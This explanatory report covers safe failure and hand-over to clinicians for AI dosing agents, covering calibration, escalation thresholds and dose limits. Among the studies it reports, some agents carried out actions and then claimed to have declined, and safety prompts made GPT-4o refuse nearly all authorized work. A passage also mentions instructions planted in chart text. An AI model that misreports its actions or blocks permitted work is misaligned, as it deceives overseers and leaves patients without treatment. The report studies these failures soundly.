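# Safe failure and human fallback for AI agents in medical dosing and other life-and-death decisions

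## What it means for a dosing system to fail safely

Software has helped clinicians choose drug doses for decades. Some AI systems now recommend doses to doctors, some renew prescriptions, and the controllers in modern insulin pumps deliver a drug around the clock without prior human approval. Any of these systems will at some point be wrong, lose its data or stop working. A *safe failure* leaves the patient in the least harmful state still achievable in time. The condition a system moves to when it can no longer be trusted is its *safe state*, and whatever takes over from the system (a nurse, a simpler controller, a paper form) is the *fallback*. For most machinery, the safe state is simply to have the power off, but stopping a drug can harm a patient who needs it, so the safe state for a dosing system is harder to define.

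### One dose, from data to effect

Suppose an infection has caused an 80 kg man's blood pressure to collapse. The usual drug is norepinephrine, which narrows the blood vessels. A dosing system recommends a dose based on his weight, kidney function, other drugs and current blood pressure. A pharmacist or a program checks the dose, a doctor orders it, a nurse fills a syringe, a pump delivers the drug, and someone monitors his blood pressure.

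A weight-based dose depends on an accurate record of the patient's weight. *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults* (Greau, Lascarrou and colleagues, 2015) describes a French intensive care unit where nurses put 0.3 mg of norepinephrine per kilogram of body weight into each syringe and topped it up to 50 mL. With that mixture, the dose in micrograms per kilogram per minute is the pump's speed in mL per hour divided by ten. An 80 kg patient's syringe should hold 24 mg, and a pump running at 5 mL per hour gives him a dose of 0.5. If his weight in pounds, 176, is entered in the field for kilograms, the syringe gets 53 mg. Every later number on the pump looks right, but he receives 2.2 times the intended dose.

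A dosing system can also confuse units. The drug's label, Pfizer's *LEVOPHED (norepinephrine bitartrate) injection, for intravenous use*, gives a starting dose of 8 to 12 micrograms per minute, without reference to weight. A system that reads the 8 as micrograms per kilogram per minute orders eighty times too much for this 80 kg man. The label also equates 1 mg of norepinephrine with 1.89 mg of its bitartrate salt, so confusing the two nearly doubles or halves the dose. The order can also name the wrong drug, such as epinephrine, a different medicine whose name lacks only the prefix "nor".

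A dosing system's data can also be out of date. If a doctor has started the antibiotic linezolid since the medication list was last updated, the list will not show it, and norepinephrine can then cause severe and prolonged high blood pressure. An old kidney test hardly matters for norepinephrine, which the body's tissues break down, but it matters a great deal for vancomycin, another antibiotic the same man might be getting, because the kidneys clear it.

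Even the last step, watching the effect, can mislead. Pfizer tells staff to measure blood pressure every two minutes until it reaches the target and every five minutes after that. But in a patient who is short of fluid, the drug can produce a normal reading while blood flow to the organs falls, so a controller that tracks only pressure would record the dose as successful.

Even when no number is wrong, a patient can be harmed because nobody acts. *A Case of Multifactorial Diabetic Ketoacidosis Acquired in the Intensive Care Unit* (Ward, Fiza and colleagues, 2019) describes a 61-year-old man with diabetes who was on an insulin drip five days after heart surgery. His blood glucose fell to 69 mg/dL, and staff reasonably paused the drip. About three hours later the reading was 182, and the hospital's protocol called for a restart at half the earlier rate. Nobody restarted the drip or recorded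 the hourly readings that the protocol required. The next recorded reading, seven and a half hours later, was 471. By then he had diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal condition in which a body short of insulin burns fat and acidic ketones build up in the blood. He recovered. Ward and colleagues list other contributors, including an antipsychotic, a heart-rhythm drug and the stress of surgery, and no AI was involved. The case is still a strong argument that a pause needs a rule for ending it, and someone or something to carry out the rule.

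AI agents, language models that plan and act through software tools, lengthen this chain. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn that a minor early error can cascade into high-impact actions. They propose controls at each stage: input filters, a check of the plan against fixed constraints, permission gates before an action, anomaly detection after it, and logs throughout. They also list rollback, the reversal of an action that went wrong, which works for a database entry but not for an injection.

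### Room for error

The *therapeutic window* is the range between a dose too small to help and a dose that harms. For norepinephrine, the usual target is a systolic pressure of 80 to 100 mm Hg. Below that, the organs get too little blood, while high doses of the drug can cut off enough blood to the fingers and toes to cause gangrene. The window also varies between patients, so a dose that looks like a gross error for one can be routine for another. Pfizer gives a typical maintenance dose of 2 to 4 micrograms per minute, but the median dose in the manual group of the French study was 0.6 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or 48 micrograms per minute for a man of 80 kg.

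A drug's margin for error depends on the width of this window and on how fast the patient can leave it. The half-life *h*, the time the body takes to remove half of the drug, is a rough guide to that speed. After a time *t* without supply, a fraction 2^(−*t*/*h*) remains. Norepinephrine's half-life is about 2.4 minutes by Pfizer's figure. *Incidence of hypotension according to the discontinuation order of vasopressors* (Freebairn and Hollander, 2019) cites a range of 2 to 6.8 minutes, and 30 minutes for vasopressin, another drug that raises blood pressure. Ten minutes after both infusions stop, about 6 percent of the norepinephrine remains (36 percent with the longest half-life) and 79 percent of the vasopressin. A rescuer therefore has much less time to respond when norepinephrine stops than when vasopressin does, though the two drugs do much the same job.

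### How much the machine decides

The same model could be used in any of the following arrangements, but its errors would have quite different consequences in each. An *advisory system* recommends a dose, which a clinician must accept before it affects the patient. The clinician may or may not notice the pounds-for-kilograms error. In *autonomous prescribing*, the software issues the prescription and a clinician reviews it later, if at all, as in Utah's pilots of prescription renewal. A pharmacist or the patient can still catch an error before it causes harm. In *closed-loop dosing*, the machine repeatedly reads a sensor and adjusts the delivery, so a bad reading can become a bad dose within minutes, with no clinician present.

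Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it stops in a harmless state when something goes wrong. Insulin pumps that pause when they predict low blood sugar come close, as long as the pause is short. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* reports on 52 such pauses in a study of ten people. The pauses lasted 41 minutes on average, none led to low blood sugar, and glucose rose by only about 23 mg/dL in those long enough to measure. A *fail-operational* system keeps working at reduced capacity, like a pump that falls back on a preset rate when it loses its sensor.

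A *silent failure* is a wrong output with no sign of trouble. Neither design protects against it, because a stop or a reduced mode begins only when something detects the fault. The case report *Relapse of diabetic ketoacidosis secondary to insulin pump malfunction* describes a 14-year-old who recovered from severe ketoacidosis, went back on her pump with new tubing, and relapsed. It took a blood ketone test to expose the malfunction. Hospitals are poorly set up to notice such faults. The British guideline *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* cautions that pharmacy review and scheduled glucose tests may both miss pump errors.

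### When stopping does harm

Having an AI system stop and call a human works as a safety rule only if the fault is noticed, a person arrives and understands it, and the remedy takes effect before harm occurs.

| What stops | Harm | Time until harm | Fallback that this time allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statin renewal | Heart attack or stroke | Probably weeks or more in a stable patient; perhaps days just after a heart attack | A clinician reviews the request |
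| Insulin pump | Ketoacidosis | Ketones within 4 to 6 hours | New tubing, an insulin pen or a drip |
| Norepinephrine infusion | Collapse of blood pressure | 1 to 2 minutes | A second pump, already loaded and connected |

People take statins for years to lower their cholesterol. In *Statin Discontinuation and Cardiovascular Events Among Older People in Denmark*, Thompson, Morin and colleagues (2021) followed 67,418 long-term users aged 75 or over. Stopping was associated with one extra cardiovascular event a year for every 112 people without earlier cardiovascular disease, and one for every 77 with it. If the excess built up evenly from the first day, which is a rough assumption, a month's gap would mean one extra event for about every 1,400 people without earlier disease and every 900 with it. The study can't establish the effect of short gaps, because Thompson and colleagues counted people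 as having stopped only 180 days after their supply ran out.

Such figures may also overstate the danger, since people often stop statins because their health is already failing. In *Target trial emulation of statin discontinuation in multimorbid older adults with polypharmacy*, those who stopped died more often within a year, but mostly of non-cardiovascular causes (20 percent versus 11). Their rate of cardiovascular events was similar to that of people who continued (7 percent versus 8), with wide margins of error. Stopping the statin is unlikely to explain that pattern.

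Stopping a statin seems riskier soon after a heart attack. The review *Statin withdrawal* reports an 11.9 percent rate of complications and deaths in hospital when treatment stopped within 24 hours of admission for one type of heart attack, compared with 5.7 percent when it continued. It also reports that short gaps seemed to add little risk in stable patients. *Does stopping a statin increase the short-term risk of a cardiovascular event?*, a summary for clinicians, makes the same distinction. However, a more recent review, *The Statin Paradox*, cites a study in which even short-term stopping was associated with an 83 percent higher rate of death, though the same distortion may affect that result. The safe state therefore depends on the patient as well as the drug. On balance, renewal software can hold a stable patient's request for a few days until a doctor looks at it, but it should get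 a person to look the same day if the patient left hospital last week after a heart attack.

When an insulin pump stops delivering insulin, its user has hours to respond. Pump users usually take no long-acting insulin, so they have no reserve if a tube blocks. The review *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls* reports that ketones appear after 4 to 6 hours, and an experiment supports this. In *Brain functions and cognition on transient insulin deprivation in type 1 diabetes*, Creo, Cortes and colleagues (2021) withheld insulin from 14 people for an average of 5.4 hours. Glucose rose to 14.4 mmol/L (about 260 mg/dL), ketones rose, and bicarbonate, which buffers acid in the blood, fell. Creo and colleagues kept the period short for safety, and some adolescents had substantial disturbances after six hours. The participants had received their insulin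 by drip, which wears off faster than insulin under the skin, so a pump user may have slightly longer.

Six hours is enough time for a person to help, provided they know the pump has failed. The British guideline suggests a new cannula, new tubing or an insulin drip, and advises every user to keep insulin pens in reserve. It also mentions that manufacturers can typically replace a pump within 24 hours, which is too slow to serve as a fallback. People are not perfectly dependable either. *Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis* reports that pump failure caused 24 of 306 admissions for ketoacidosis at one Norwegian hospital, three of them in users of automated delivery, while forgotten or deliberately omitted insulin caused 91. These counts don't give failure rates without the number of people on each treatment.

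Norepinephrine stops working 1 to 2 minutes after the infusion ends, and Pfizer warns of a marked fall in blood pressure after a sudden stop. A doctor who answers a pager will come too late, so the replacement has to be in place before the fault. Even a planned swap is risky, and an unplanned stop would presumably be worse. Greau and colleagues followed 411 syringe changes in 50 patients. Mean pressure dropped by a fifth or more in 12.4 percent of changes made by hand by a trained nurse at the bedside, and in 5.5 percent of those made automatically by linked pumps. Falls below 50 mm Hg were about equally common, at 4.7 and 4.1 percent. The comparison was not fully random, because the researchers put all the later patients in the automatic group to reach their target number. *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* reports that other studies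 found instability in 5 to 38 percent of changes, depending partly on the definition.

A norepinephrine controller that crashes should probably leave the pump running at its last rate and sound an alarm. But if the fault is an overdose, the label's instruction is to stop the drug until the patient stabilizes. The safe state depends on how the system has failed, and a system that has lost its blood pressure reading may be unable to determine that.

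### Risk and the trouble with averages

Risk is probability times severity, added up over the ways a system can fail:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

A hypothetical example shows why accuracy is a poor measure of safety. Suppose an error that causes a day of nausea has severity 1 and one that causes a death has severity 10,000. System A makes 100 errors in 10,000 doses, all causing nausea, for a total severity of 100. System B makes only ten errors in the same number of doses, but nine cause nausea and one is fatal, for a total of 10,009. B is right 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for A, but it is about a hundred times as dangerous. How much worse a death is than a day of nausea is a value judgment, but any reasonable answer ranks B as more dangerous.

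Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Gets it Wrong*, also argues against average scores, and sorts medication errors into missed dangers, false alarms and wrong doses. The argument is sound, but Alsayed made up the AI outputs in the accompanying exercise, so its finding that missed dangers were the most common error reflects only those invented examples. A false alarm that stops a norepinephrine pump can do harm within minutes, so Alsayed's view that false alarms are the less dangerous kind of error does not always hold.

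Rare errors are also hard to find by testing. If a system makes no severe errors in 1,000 independent test cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a hospital that gives 1,000 such doses a day would average three severe errors daily. This bound also applies only if the test cases resemble the patients the system will be used on, and often they don't.

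Evidence on how well these risks can be contained comes from engineering theory, tests of models, experiments on human reviewers, trials with patients and Utah's pilots. Accident investigations and surveillance after release can reveal problems that those studies are too small or too short to catch, while law and opinion surveys cover questions outside their scope.

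## How an AI agent decides when to hand a case to a person

A dosing system that can call on a clinician needs a rule for when to do so. Most proposed rules rely on the system's confidence, its own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the system acts; otherwise it *escalates*, which means it passes the case to a clinician. It may also *abstain*, or give no recommendation, whether or not it escalates. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that autonomous prescribing is unsafe without such a threshold. No clinician takes part in the first decision, so the confidence estimate alone determines whether anyone looks at the case.

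### What a second look is worth

Answering only above a threshold is called *selective prediction*. Raising the threshold lowers the system's *coverage*, the share of cases it handles alone, and should also lower its error rate on those cases.

Suppose software handles 10,000 requests for prescription renewals and gets 200 wrong, or 2 percent. If it instead escalates the 2,000 requests with the lowest confidence to a person, and these contain 150 of the errors, then the other 8,000 contain only 50. The error rate on the requests it handles alone falls to about 0.6 percent, but people have to handle a fifth of all requests. Escalation lowers the error rate this way only if the software tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, the 2,000 escalated requests would contain about 40 errors, and the rate among the rest would still be about 2 percent.

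Where to put the threshold depends on costs. Let *e* be the probability that the system's answer is wrong, *L* the harm if a wrong answer reaches the patient, *r* the cost of a review, and *m* the share of errors that the reviewer misses. The expected costs are:

Acting alone: eL

Escalating: r + emL

Escalation is cheaper when eL > r + emL, which rearranges to:

e > r / ((1 − m)L)

If the loss from a wrong dose is 1,000 times the loss from a review (L = 1000, r = 1) and the reviewer misses 30 percent of errors (m = 0.3), the threshold is an error probability of 1/700, or about 0.14 percent. The system should therefore act alone only when it is at least 99.86 percent likely to be right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow (1970), whose version gives declining to answer a fixed penalty and is the special case in which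 the reviewer catches every error. In both versions, the threshold is based on the losses rather than on the model.

Under this formula, fewer cases are worth escalating when the reviewer is worse. A reviewer who misses 90 percent of errors, for example, raises the threshold to 1 percent. The review cost *r* also has to include any harm from waiting. That harm is close to zero for a stable patient's statin, but with norepinephrine, which stops working within a minute or two, waiting could do nearly as much harm as the error itself. Once *r* reaches 700 in this example, the threshold is 100 percent and waiting for a reviewer is never worth it, no matter how doubtful the dose is. The formula also assumes that reviewers never replace a right answer with a wrong one, which is optimistic.

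The rule's biggest weakness is that the system has to supply the error rate *e* itself. Suppose it puts *e* at 0.1 percent for a group of cases where the true rate is 2 percent. By its own figure, the expected loss per case is 1 if it acts alone and 1.3 if it escalates, so it acts alone. It has applied the rule correctly, but at the true error rate the expected loss from acting alone is 20 per case, nearly three times the 7 from escalating (1 for the review and 6 for the errors the reviewer misses).

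### Is the stated confidence right?

A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence, 90 percent should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level:

Pr(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

The most common measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Another measure, the *Brier score*, is the average of (stated confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score also improves when a system separates easy cases from hard ones. This matters because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a system that states its overall accuracy as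 its confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which cases to escalate.

Both measures are coarse for this purpose. If the stated probability is 0.1 percent and the true one is 2 percent, the calibration error is 0.019. That looks excellent, but the same gap caused a loss of 13 per case in the example above.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, measured the calibration of five language models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each model picked an answer and stated its confidence. In a second round, the researchers replaced the right answer to every question with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted how often the models chose it. Their second-round figures for one model, LLaMA-3, don't add up. The other four did as follows:

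| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence | Wrong with over 80% confidence (share of all questions) | Chose "insufficient information" in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% | 36.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 23.8% |

GPT-5 was close to calibrated, but its calibration error of 0.040 was still about twice the gap that caused the damage in the example. The other models were overconfident, Mistral extremely so. The researchers also added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete, but these barely changed the models' confidence. The strongest warning lowered GPT-5's confidence from 80.9 to 79.8 percent.

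In the second round, GPT-5 picked a wrong answer four times out of five. However, its average confidence dropped to 69.1 percent, and only 18.6 percent of its answers were both wrong and above 80 percent confidence. Although the model rarely chose to abstain, a fixed rule outside it that escalated every answer with confidence of 80 percent or lower would have caught about three quarters of the wrong answers. The same rule would also escalate many correct answers, since GPT-5's average confidence on the intact questions was only about 81 percent. It therefore seems better to have the model report its confidence and a separate program decide whether to escalate, using a tested threshold.

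The second round was also slightly unfair. The questions still contained enough information to work out the answer, even though it was missing from the list, so there was some reason to reject "insufficient information". The newest model in the study, GPT-5, is more than a year old.

*Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that on harder questions, a model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with every method tested. The questions came from MedXpertQA, a set about medical images that requires several steps of clinical reasoning. Developers can often correct overconfidence by rescaling a model's numbers, so that a stated 95 percent becomes 80, but rescaling can't help if wrong answers get the same confidence as right ones. Software with that flaw could escalate a fifth of its cases without lowering the error rate on the rest.

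Exam questions are probably harder than routine renewals, but nothing here suggests that a language model's stated confidence can support a threshold of 99.86 percent. A cautious system would therefore escalate nearly every case. LaRocco and colleagues accept this, writing that a system meeting their conditions would look more like closely supervised decision support than an autonomous agent.

### A guarantee for the average patient

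*Conformal prediction* offers a guarantee that holds even when the model's probabilities are badly off. Instead of one answer, it produces a set of answers, which tends to be larger when the model is less certain. Suppose renewal software chooses among four actions: renew, renew at a lower dose, order a blood test, or refuse. The version called *split* conformal prediction would work like this:

1. Set aside 999 past requests that played no part in the model's training and for which clinicians have settled the right action.
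2. Give each request a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right action.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate, say 10 percent, and sort the scores. The 900th smallest is the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new request, score all four actions in the same way and keep those that score 0.85 or less. These are the actions with a probability of at least 0.15.
5. If exactly one action remains, take it. Otherwise, escalate.

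If the model gives "renew" a probability of 0.93, no other action can reach 0.15, so the software goes ahead with the renewal. If it gives "renew" 0.70 and "renew at a lower dose" 0.20, both reach 0.15, so a clinician decides.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right action at least 90 percent of the time. If the new request comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model produces larger sets.

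But the 90 percent is an average over all patients, so it can hide very poor results for some of them. Suppose 5 percent of patients have kidney failure. If the sets contain the right action for 94 percent of the other patients and only 14 percent of those with kidney failure, the average is exactly 90 percent and the guarantee holds, but a doctor treating a patient with kidney failure can't rely on it.

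The guarantee doesn't cover the cases that the software handles alone, either. With an overall miss rate of 10 percent, if half of all sets contain a single action and all the misses fall in that half, one in five of the actions the software takes alone is wrong. The 10 percent rate is also far above the 0.14 percent threshold. Developers can set a lower miss rate, but then the sets grow and more cases go to clinicians.

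Finally, the guarantee no longer holds after a *distribution shift*, when new cases differ from those used to set the cutoff. If the 999 old requests came from stable outpatients and the software starts to receive requests from people just out of hospital, the new scores are no longer equally likely to take any rank. The five steps include no check that would reveal this change.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied the method to medical exam questions, with a 10 percent miss rate, and proposed using set size as a signal to abstain. They deleted key details from some questions and added an explicit option to abstain to others. Adding the option generally changed set size far more than deleting details did, though part of that effect may be mechanical, since an extra option gives the model one more place to put probability. Larger models and step-by-step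 reasoning brought little improvement. The relatively small effect of missing details is a bad sign for dosing, because a gap such as a missing kidney test should make the set much larger and trigger an escalation.

### Modeling the reviewer as well

The threshold formula assumes that the reviewer has the same miss rate for every case. *Learning to defer* drops that assumption. Developers train the model and its hand-over rule together, using records of what human experts decided and what turned out to be right. Lin and colleagues explain that the best rule is then to defer when the machine's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the added loss from asking.

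Suppose again that an error counts as a loss of 1,000 and a review as a loss of 1. A system has a 5 percent chance of being wrong about a rare drug interaction, and the doctor on call, who can't see the full record, has a 6 percent chance. The expected loss is 50 if the system acts and 61 if it defers, so it should act. In another case, the system has a 1 percent chance of error and an experienced pharmacist has a 0.1 percent chance. The expected loss is now 10 for acting and 2 for deferring, so the system should defer, even though it is more confident than in the first case. A rule to defer whenever the system's chance of error is above 2 percent would get both cases wrong.

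Mozannar and Sontag showed in a 2020 paper, cited by Lin and colleagues, that some common training methods based on confidence can fail to find the best rule for deferring to a person, even with unlimited data. Their solution was to treat "defer" as one more answer the model can learn to give.

The larger difficulty is that reviewers change. A rule fitted to the decisions of a daytime pharmacist won't fit those of a night doctor with forty patients. The rule can also make reviewers less accurate by sending them too many cases. If tired staff miss 90 percent of errors instead of 30, each review catches only a seventh as many. Experiments on human reviewers, covered later, give some idea of realistic miss rates, but a hospital would have to keep measuring its own.

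### Ignorance and ambiguity

When a case is handed over, the screen should show the clinician different information depending on why the system was uncertain. Uncertainty is *epistemic* when the model was trained on data from too few similar patients, so more data would help. It is *aleatoric* when the case itself is ambiguous. For example, two drugs may be equally reasonable, and no amount of training data would settle the choice.

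One way to tell them apart is to ask several models. Suppose two models choose between drug A and drug B. If each gives both drugs 50 percent, they agree that the choice is open, which points to ambiguity. If one gives A 99 percent and the other gives B 99 percent, the average is again 50–50, but at least one model is badly wrong, which points to ignorance. The standard formula captures this with entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

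total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between models

In bits, the total is 1 in both cases. The disagreement is 0 in the first and about 0.92 in the second.

LaRocco and colleagues propose different displays for ambiguity and ignorance. In an ambiguous case, the clinician should see the competing options with the system's confidence in each, because the comparison rests on real data. In a case of ignorance, the clinician should see the patient's data without a recommendation, because any recommendation would have no sound basis and people tend to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong (*automation bias*). The clinicians they surveyed tended to agree, though they were more divided about ignorance.

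The proposal is sensible but hard to implement with current language models. A hospital normally runs one model, so there is no disagreement between models to measure, and the formula counts all of the model's uncertainty as ambiguity even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Lin and colleagues describe workarounds, such as comparing several variants of the same model. Asking the model why it is uncertain doesn't seem to be a good substitute, because language models struggled to identify the cause of their uncertainty on ConfuseBench, a benchmark cited in *EARS* (2026).

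When it is unclear whether a system's uncertainty comes from an ambiguous case or a gap in its knowledge, the display should probably withhold the recommendation by default. If there is a gap, a list of options with percentages could steer the clinician toward an unsupported dose. Withholding the list when the case is merely ambiguous delays the clinician only a little.

### Agents that take many steps

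An AI agent might read a chart, work out a dose, cancel the old prescription and issue a new one. Suppose it takes ten steps and has a 99 percent chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds only about 90 percent of the time. Keeping the total error rate below 0.14 percent would require an error rate of no more than about 0.014 percent at each step.

In practice, errors at different steps are rarely independent, so even perfect calibration at every step doesn't give the right chance of success for the whole task. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent takes two steps that both succeed if a single coin toss lands heads. The agent is perfectly calibrated if it states a 50 percent chance for each step. Multiplying the two gives 25 percent, but the true chance that both succeed is 50 percent. If the first step instead needs heads and the second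 needs tails, the agent is still perfectly calibrated at each step, but the true chance is zero. Opening the wrong patient's chart is like the first case, because that one error makes every later step wrong.

The agent therefore needs a running estimate for the whole task. In experiments with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averages over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task.

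Timing also matters, because a hand-over is most useful before the agent does something irreversible. Two agents may be equally likely to fail but at different stages. One hasn't changed anything yet and could settle its doubt by asking the patient a question. The other has already canceled the old prescription and can't issue the new one. A risk threshold would hand over both cases or neither, although a hand-over would prevent harm in the first and could only limit it in the second. This is the main argument for building abstention into agents from the start. Agents should finish their checks before taking any step they can't undo, and not take it if something is missing.

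AI agents don't reliably recognize when to hand a case to a person. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. Each pair consisted of a task the agent should carry out and a version with one detail changed so that it should refuse or ask, for example because a tool failed or two records conflicted. An agent scored only if it handled both versions correctly, so one that always acted or always refused would get zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5 percent of pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1 percent of those where they should have refused or asked.

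Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average score of 28 percent. The medical equivalent would be a chart that lists two different weights for the same patient. The models were no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it only required a report. When the warning sign appeared partway through a task, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had already returned it to the agent, so most of them didn't come from missing information. In 2.6 percent of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it carried out the action and then reported that it had declined, which in a hospital would leave a false record. None of the tasks was medical, a language model generated them, and each model attempted each task only once, so the exact figures may not carry over to prescribing, but the pattern is still worrying.

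Telling agents to be careful has mixed results. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bonagiri and colleagues, in which instructions to quit when uncertain made agents substantially safer with very little loss of helpfulness. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested agents on 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones, drawn from personnel administration and computer operations, and found that the effect depends on the model. Safety instructions raised the share of hazardous actions that GPT-4o stopped from 53 to 83 percent, but reduced the number of properly authorized actions it carried out from 19 of 24 to 1. With the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out more of the authorized actions, 15 instead of 11. An agent that refuses nearly everything isn't safe for patients, because refusing to renew a prescription can also leave someone without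 a drug.

### Errors that raise no doubt

With any of these methods, a system can't escalate an error that doesn't lower its confidence. If someone confuses pounds with kilograms, for example, the system may calculate the dose correctly for the wrong weight, with high confidence. Lin and colleagues cite work on safety-critical systems in which outdated data, unclear hand-overs to people and slow coordination contributed more to several failures than the model's own errors did.

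Calibration is only a partial answer because it can account for how often hidden errors occur but can't identify which cases contain them. Suppose one weight in 500 is in the wrong unit and the model can't detect which ones. A calibrated system would never give an error rate below 0.2 percent for a weight-based dose. That is above the 0.14 percent threshold, so the system would have to escalate every such dose.

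The best response is to look for these errors with checks outside the model. A simple program could compare the new weight with last month's and stop the order if the weight has doubled. If such checks caught most of the hidden errors, the system might be able to handle some doses alone again. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested checks of this kind, which run before each action regardless of the model's confidence and look for missing inputs, facts the agent hasn't verified, and actions nobody has approved. The checks stopped 87.5 to 91 percent of the hazardous actions, depending on the model, and allowed 75 to 92 percent of the authorized ones. The second range is rough because there were only 24 authorized actions, and the scenarios were simulated. But for all seven models, the checks stopped more hazardous actions than instructions did, and they avoided the collapse seen in GPT-4o.

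Outside checks are less useful if they tend to miss the same errors as the model they check. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for answering patients' questions that first asks for missing context, such as age, pregnancy and the severity of symptoms. One language model then writes a reply, and another scores it separately for clinical risk and for invented content. The system releases the reply only if both scores are low. Asking for context is a good way to get information that the model would otherwise guess. The scoring is harder to trust, because the scorer is also a language model. If it misses a tenth of the first model's errors at random, a 2 percent error rate falls to 0.2 percent, but the rate may hardly fall at all if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

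Checks that don't use a language model are preferable, such as required fields, comparisons with earlier records, and hard limits that block a dose whatever the model recommends. These checks catch only the errors someone anticipated. To find others, a hospital can have clinicians review a random sample of cases where the system's confidence was high. The sample has to be large, because showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 0.14 percent takes about 2,100 cases with no errors found, or about 3,000 if reviewers miss 30 percent of errors.

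## Dose limits and back-up controllers, with insulin pumps as the worked case

A confidence threshold can't catch errors the model makes confidently, so dosing systems also need protections that don't depend on the model's confidence. The simplest is a *hard limit*, a fixed rule outside the model. Others include calculating the dose in ordinary software, checking it a second time, and handing control to a simpler machine. Automated insulin pumps combine several of these protections and are probably the best evidence that a machine can safely adjust a drug dose without prior human approval.

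### Choosing a limit

Norepinephrine shows why limits are hard to set. The median dose in the French intensive care study was equivalent to 48 micrograms per minute for an 80 kg man, far above the typical dose on the label. A limit of 20 would catch many errors but would also deny at least half of such patients the dose they were getting. A limit of 200 would allow the high doses that very sick patients may need and still catch the unit error that turns 8 micrograms per minute into 640. But it would miss the pounds-for-kilograms error, which turns a dose of 40 into 88, so the program still has to compare the weight with earlier records.

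When a dose is over the limit, the program can reject it or cut it to the highest permitted value. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, calls the second option clamping. Clamping suits an insulin pump whose algorithm requests slightly too much. It is the wrong response to the unit error, because cutting 640 to 200 would still give the patient 25 times the intended 8 micrograms. A request that far out of range means an earlier step has gone wrong, so the program should reject it, keep the last accepted rate running and call someone.

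Allergy and interaction checks are limits that depend on the patient's record instead of a number. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) gives an example for an agent that advises clinicians on doses. Before each recommendation, a program outside the model compares the drug with the patient's allergies and current medicines. If it finds a conflict, it blocks the recommendation and puts the case in a high-priority queue. The agent must also cite an approved pharmacology source for every dose. The checks still apply if someone has planted instructions to the agent in the chart's free text.

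Kumar and Jha offer this as an illustration and report no measurements. The check depends on an accurate medication list, and would miss the interaction between norepinephrine and linezolid if the list were out of date. Requiring a citation gives limited protection, because a program can easily confirm that a source is on the approved list but not that the dose follows from it. Blocking every conflict would be too strict for emergencies, since a patient on linezolid whose blood pressure is collapsing may still need norepinephrine, at a lower dose and with closer monitoring.

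A second check of the dose, such as having one language model score another's output, adds little if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Two programs that read an incorrect weight from the same field will accept the same wrong dose, even if different companies wrote them. Weighing the patient again is a better second check than repeating the calculation. The Therac-25, a radiation machine that overdosed patients in the 1980s, relied on software alone for safeguards that earlier models also built into hardware.

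None of these checks can detect that a system has stopped responding, so engineers add a *watchdog*, a separate timer that monitors a regular signal, or "heartbeat", and raises an alarm or switches to the fallback when the signal stops. With norepinephrine, the watchdog has to react within seconds. A heartbeat proves only that a program is running, so a program stuck on a ten-minute-old blood pressure reading may still send one. Each heartbeat should therefore include the time of the latest reading. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend "reasonableness checks", which test whether incoming data fall within a plausible range.

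### Leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software

Language models make arithmetic errors that a calculator doesn't, so many designs have the model read the chart and explain the result while a conventional program calculates the dose. TDM-AID, a system tested at Hospital Tengku Ampuan Rahimah in Malaysia, divides the work this way, combining a validated calculation program with GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) and a tool for searching guidelines. It is for dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its level in the blood gets too high, so pharmacists measure that level and adjust the dose.

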